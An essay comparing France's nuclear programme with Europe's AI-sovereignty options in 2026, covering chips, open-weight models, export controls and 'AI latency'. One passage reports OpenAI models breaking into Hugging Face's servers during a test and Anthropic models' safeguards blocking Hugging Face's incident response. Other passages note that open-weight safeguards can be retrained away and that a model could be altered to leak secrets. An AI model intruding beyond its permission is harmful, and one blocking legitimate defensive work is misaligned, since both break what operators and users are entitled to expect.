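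A medium-sized country could afford the bomb on its own. The CEA estimates that the whole French force cost 150 to 160 billion euros from 1960 to 1990, or about 5 billion a year. In The Straits Times' *Where is Europe's AI boom?* (2026), Soumaya Keynes mentions a figure of roughly €800 billion over three years for the EU to build a frontier model, an idea she treats as far-fetched. That would be about fifty times the annual cost of the French nuclear force. Even if the figure is five times too high, France could not afford it alone.

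The sharpest contrast is in materials. France made its first bombs from its own uranium, but Europe has no comparable source of advanced AI chips. Draghi has admitted that Europe is far behind in making them (Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor, *Draghi*). The Commission wants to double the EU's share of the world chip market to 20 per cent by 2030, at an estimated cost of €120 billion, according to The National (2026). But that share would include chips for cars and factory machines, so Europe could meet the target without making any chips fit for training AI models.

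Europe does control one essential step in chipmaking. The Dutch company ASML makes the lithography machines that the factories in Taiwan need to print the finest circuits onto silicon. A group that includes the economist Philippe Aghion and the former EU commissioner Margrethe Vestager wants an alliance of willing EU states to exploit this position, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *A Nobel laureate and a former EU commissioner say Europe has one*. France had nothing similar to withhold from the United States in 1958. Stopping the machines would also reduce the supply of chips that Europe needs, so threatening to stop them is more useful than doing it.

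| | France and the bomb | France and the EU in AI, late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign experience | Four CEA scientists back from wartime work in North America | Mistral's founders, from Google DeepMind and Meta |
| Essential material | Uranium mined in France | Nvidia chips made in Taiwan |
| Production | Two reactors planned in 1952 to make about 45 kg of plutonium a year | 3,800 chips at Mistral; 5 per cent of world AI computing capacity in Europe |
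| Means of use | A French aircraft industry, with American tankers | Industry and public services that rely on non-EU suppliers for over 80 per cent of their digital products, according to The National |
| Time to a first result | Eight years from the plutonium plan to the test | Three and a half years from Mistral's founding to Large 4 |

### How good does a model have to be?

Gallois argued that a small nuclear force could deter the Soviet Union without equalling Soviet strength. In many uses of AI, though, how good a model needs to be depends on what rivals have. A company's programmers or a country's cyber defenders can lose ground when their rivals get a better model, even if their own works as well as it did last year.

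The research group Epoch AI found in the spring that the best open-weight models had lagged the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that the gap in cybersecurity was six to seven months by October. That is a long time for a defender, because an attacker with the newest model may find flaws that the defender's older model misses.

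Most work does not need the best model in the world. Shamir, an analyst at the research institute RAND Europe, argued during the June shutdown that the European economy would lose little in the short run, because other models could do most of what customers wanted from Fable 5. A tax office that loses its American supplier, for example, only needs a model that can process returns as well as the old one did. So the comparison with deterrence holds better for keeping services running than for competing with American companies or stopping hackers.

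Nuclear forces went out of date too. In 1973 Galley feared that Soviet defences would make France's missiles obsolete by 1982, but that gave France nearly a decade to respond. A European AI programme would have to produce a new model every few months to stay close to the frontier, for as long as the race lasted.

### Companies, customers and open weights

In the 1950s the US government held the secrets of weapon design, and France could not buy them from a private firm. AI developers, by contrast, want foreign customers. This makes a complete and lasting exclusion harder to maintain, but it also weakens the case for building a domestic substitute. A French bank that can subscribe to an American model has little reason to pay for a weaker French one until it loses access. The French bomb faced no such competition, because France could not buy an American one.

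Commercial interest did not protect French buyers in the 1960s, when Washington refused Control Data a licence to sell the CEA a computer. That embargo is a closer precedent for AI than the secrecy law of 1946, because computers, like AI, have many civilian uses.

The companies also set their own limits, and in one case these blocked a user's work without any American order. In July 2026, during a test, OpenAI models broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Nolan reports that Hugging Face's team tried to respond with Anthropic's models, but the models' safeguards blocked much of the work, and the team switched to an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai.

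Open-weight models had no nuclear counterpart, since nobody in 1958 released a finished warhead for others to copy. Pierre Stock, Mistral's vice-president of science, told Nolan that once a developer has published a model's weights, "it's impossible to cut off access". That is true of the copies users already have, but those copies will become outdated if the developer keeps the next version private. The Soviet Union showed the danger of relying on future help when it stopped its technical assistance to China's nuclear program around 1960.

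The strongest open-weight models come from China. According to Epoch AI, China's best models, open-weight or not, have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023. Stock warned that Beijing might restrict exports of Chinese models, and that someone could alter a model to leak a company's secrets. He was promoting a competing product, but a European defence ministry would have to take both risks seriously. Large 4 avoids them. Its licence lets anyone download and adapt the model, although companies need Mistral's permission to offer it to others as a service.

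### Refusing chips to a programme already under way

Once Marcoule was running on French uranium, Washington could not stop it from producing plutonium. An American ban on chip exports would likewise leave Mistral's existing chips running, but it would do more damage the more ambitious a European programme became. Mistral plans to expand its computing power a hundredfold, and almost all of that expansion would depend on new chips. France could not avoid the ban by ordering chips from Taiwan, because American export law also applies to the factories there.

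How much being shut out would hurt an ally depends on what makes AI models better. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote on 4 December 2026 that better algorithms have contributed more than extra computing power to the recent growth in what models can do. Anthropic used fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier.

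Mistral may not have been very far below that level. If each of its 3,800 chips can perform about 2.5 × 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, and Mistral used 40 per cent of that capacity throughout the two months of training that Franzen reports, the total comes to about 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, a fifth of Kaplan's figure. This estimate is rough, and Kaplan gave an upper limit, so the real difference could be smaller for some models. The estimate suggests that Large 4 trails Claude for reasons well beyond the size of a single training run.

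If so, Europe's problem is more like France's lack of warhead designs than its lack of enriched uranium. Goldschmidt's view that there was no nuclear secret, only difficult techniques, fits AI well. Researchers change employers and publish papers, and a developer can train a model on a stronger model's answers. One well-informed recruit could tell a European laboratory which approach works, as the British message of 1967 did for the CEA.

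But Kaplan also called computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Developers find better algorithms by running many experiments, and those experiments need chips. A laboratory with few chips can copy existing methods but will struggle to discover new ones. Chip controls would therefore do more to prevent France from taking the lead in AI than to prevent it from copying the leaders.

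Kaplan's figures also show a weakness in the 2025 framework. Its limits on model weights applied only above a threshold, and most of Anthropic's 2026 models fell below it.

### What Europe could do

The most complete answer to exclusion is a full European "stack" of chips, data centres, cloud services and models that no foreign government can switch off. Lagarde gave the best argument for it. Once AI runs border checks, trains and bank payments, she said, a withdrawal of access would "reach every sector at once", and a trade partner could threaten to cut off access in a dispute about tariffs or digital taxes. Ward-Jackson and McBride (2026), in *How Nuclear Deterrence Can Inform Europe’s AI Strategy*, cite an estimated cost of 300 billion dollars over a decade and reject the plan as unaffordable.

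The estimate may even be too low. It comes to 30 billion dollars a year, and Shamir notes that Meta will invest 125 billion in 2026 alone and still trails OpenAI and Anthropic. Europe might get infrastructure it controlled for 300 billion dollars, but probably not models as good as the American ones. Some of the spending might pay for itself. According to ECFR's *Tomorrow’s market today*, a megawatt-hour of electricity cost about 95 dollars on European wholesale markets in 2025, and could have earned about 8,540 dollars if used to power the newest AI chips for rent. That revenue figure leaves out the cost of the chips, but it helps explain why private investors might help pay for data centres.

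Others think Europe should not enter the race at all. In *The smart second mover*, Luis Garicano and Jesús Saa-Requejo call a "sovereign" European AI a costly mistake. They argue that nobody yet knows who will make the profits. It may be the chip companies or the firms that use AI in ordinary businesses, so a huge investment in models is a bet on one outcome among many. Europe also pays two to three times as much for energy as the United States. They would rather Europe concentrated on using AI well. The potential gain is large. Draghi cites a European Central Bank forecast that rapid adoption would add 0.3 to 0.4 percentage points to annual productivity growth, which has been almost zero since 2022.

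Most of America's allies made a similar choice about nuclear weapons. Italy, Norway and the Netherlands relied on American protection and spent their money on other things, and none of them had reason to regret it. But they were relying on a promise to defend them in a war that never came. A country that runs its hospitals and tax offices on foreign AI relies on the supplier every day, and adoption alone leaves it without a fallback.

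Ward-Jackson and McBride propose "AI latency" as a middle course. The term comes from nuclear strategy, where a latent power is a state that could build a bomb fairly quickly but has not done so. Their example is Japan, which has a large civilian nuclear industry and a stock of plutonium. In the same way, Europe would not keep a frontier model of its own, but would be able to produce a "good enough" one in a crisis. A coalition of willing states would need five things:

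- a permanent laboratory that adapts leading open-weight models
- shared data and computing power on European soil
- engineers who know every stage of building a model
- government offices that are used to switching from one supplier to another
- an agreed trigger, comparable to NATO's promise of mutual defence, for starting the emergency effort

France itself was a latent nuclear power in the mid-1950s, and it tested a bomb within two years of Gaillard's order. An AI crisis would leave much less time. Ordinary customers got Fable 5 back after about two and a half weeks, while Large 4 took about two months to train and several more weeks to refine. Only the fourth part of the plan would have helped in that cut-off, because an office could have switched at once to an open-weight model it had already tested. The emergency effort would matter only in a longer dispute, and only if the chips were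 already in place.

The trigger may be the hardest part. Ward-Jackson and McBride fear that governments will be paralysed if they cannot agree on what counts as a crisis. The Diffusion Framework would have treated France and Poland differently, so the two might well have disagreed about whether it was a crisis.

A wider group of middle powers would have more to bargain with. Shamir suggests that France, Germany and the Netherlands work with Britain, India, Japan, South Korea and Canada. Together, these countries have much of the chip supply chain, strong testing institutes and many paying customers. They could also pool their purchases, as European governments did to build the Eurofighter jet. The Tony Blair Institute also wants a Europe that includes countries outside the EU, and would treat digital sovereignty as a matter of having leverage rather than being self-sufficient.

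France's record with such partnerships is discouraging. De Gaulle ended the nuclear talks with West Germany and Italy within weeks of taking office, and a later French government abandoned the joint computer venture Unidata. Each partner also has a reason to make a separate deal with Washington. Britain regained its early access to American models in October 2026 by lobbying on its own behalf.

The last strategy is to bargain for guaranteed access. Shamir proposes that Europe build data centres quickly and rent them to American developers, who are short of computing power. A company that needed European capacity and revenue would press Washington not to cut Europe off. But a reader commenting on his article objected that Anthropic would have had to obey the June order wherever its computers were. The objection is sound, because a contract with Anthropic could not have protected a French customer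 from a US export order. Only an agreement with the US government could do that, and it would need terms that a later administration could not easily drop. Washington made such a promise to Britain in their 1958 nuclear agreement, but Britain already had a hydrogen bomb by then.

A government could encourage companies to use American models, keep an open-weight model ready and bargain for better terms at the same time. Building the full stack would be harder to combine with these strategies because its cost would leave less money for everything else.

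### 1946, 1958 or Nassau?

The order of 12 June 2026 most resembles the McMahon Act. Both shut out every ally, even people who had helped build the technology (the British in 1946, Anthropic's foreign employees in 2026). But the Act was a general law that kept Britain out of weapon design for twelve years, whereas the order applied to two models from one company, and its restrictions on Fable 5 lasted less than three weeks.

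The Diffusion Framework of 2025 had more in common with the 1958 amendment because it gave some allies, this time including France, better access than others. The 2025 rule named its partners instead of setting a test for them to meet, so the ranking was more public and a second-tier ally could do less to change it. Britain's readmission in 1958 more closely resembles what happened in October 2026, when American companies regained permission to share models with the British testing institute before release. In both cases Britain had built up skills that the Americans found useful, but in 2026 it only regained the chance to examine American models, whereas in 1958 it had gained the right to make better weapons of its own.

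The Nassau agreement is the best comparison for the Trump administration's "full-stack" export packages. Britain got a first-rate missile but remained dependent on the United States, which made it. The American conditions may differ this time. Kennedy wanted allied nuclear forces placed under NATO, while Draghi expects that a future American government could tie access to frontier models to changes in Europe's digital rules or taxes.

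For most European customers, everyday access to American AI already works much as access to American missiles did for Britain after Nassau. They can buy almost everything, but the supplier can stop selling to them. Unlike Britain, they have no formal agreement with Washington that promises continued supply.

### For and against restricting access

The case for restriction is strongest for models that make new kinds of attack possible. If a model can break into computer networks more effectively than any before it, a short delay gives defenders time to fix their software before criminals get the same abilities. Each additional user also increases the risk of theft or misuse. Once a model's weights are public, nobody can recall it, and Maier points out that anyone can retrain it to remove its safeguards. Some Europeans accept this reasoning. Aura Salla, a member of the European Parliament,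 said after the June order that Europe was "better off without these models" because their safeguards were too weak.

Chip controls have a different justification, which is to keep advanced chips from reaching China through countries that enforce export rules badly. Kennedy's argument that each independent nuclear force encourages the next could also apply to AI. If France builds frontier models to avoid depending on America, Germany or Poland may want their own, and each new developer could cut corners on safety.

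But delaying access to a dangerous model to keep it from criminals also keeps it from allied defenders. French hospitals and power companies use much of the same software as American ones, and attackers can strike while they wait for an export licence. Britain's testers were useful to the United States because they looked for faults that American teams might miss. Withholding a dangerous model from the public for a few weeks is easier to justify than withholding it from allied governments that are trying to secure their networks.

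Substitutes make a long restriction harder to justify. After 1946, Britain took six years to test a bomb and France took fourteen. The best open-weight models were only four months behind the frontier in the spring of 2026, and at most seven months behind in cybersecurity in October. An American refusal might therefore gain the United States months, and in that time some of the rejected customers would move to Chinese models. Hugging Face was only trying to repair the damage from an American company's test, and it had turned to a Chinese model within weeks of the June order.

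Restricting chips could hold an ally back for longer than restricting models, since Europe can download models but would have to build its own chip factories. It would also have worse side effects on a friendly country, because it would slow German car makers and Polish hospitals as well as the laboratory that Washington meant to target. All of them would then have a reason to support the expensive European alternatives they have so far been reluctant to buy.
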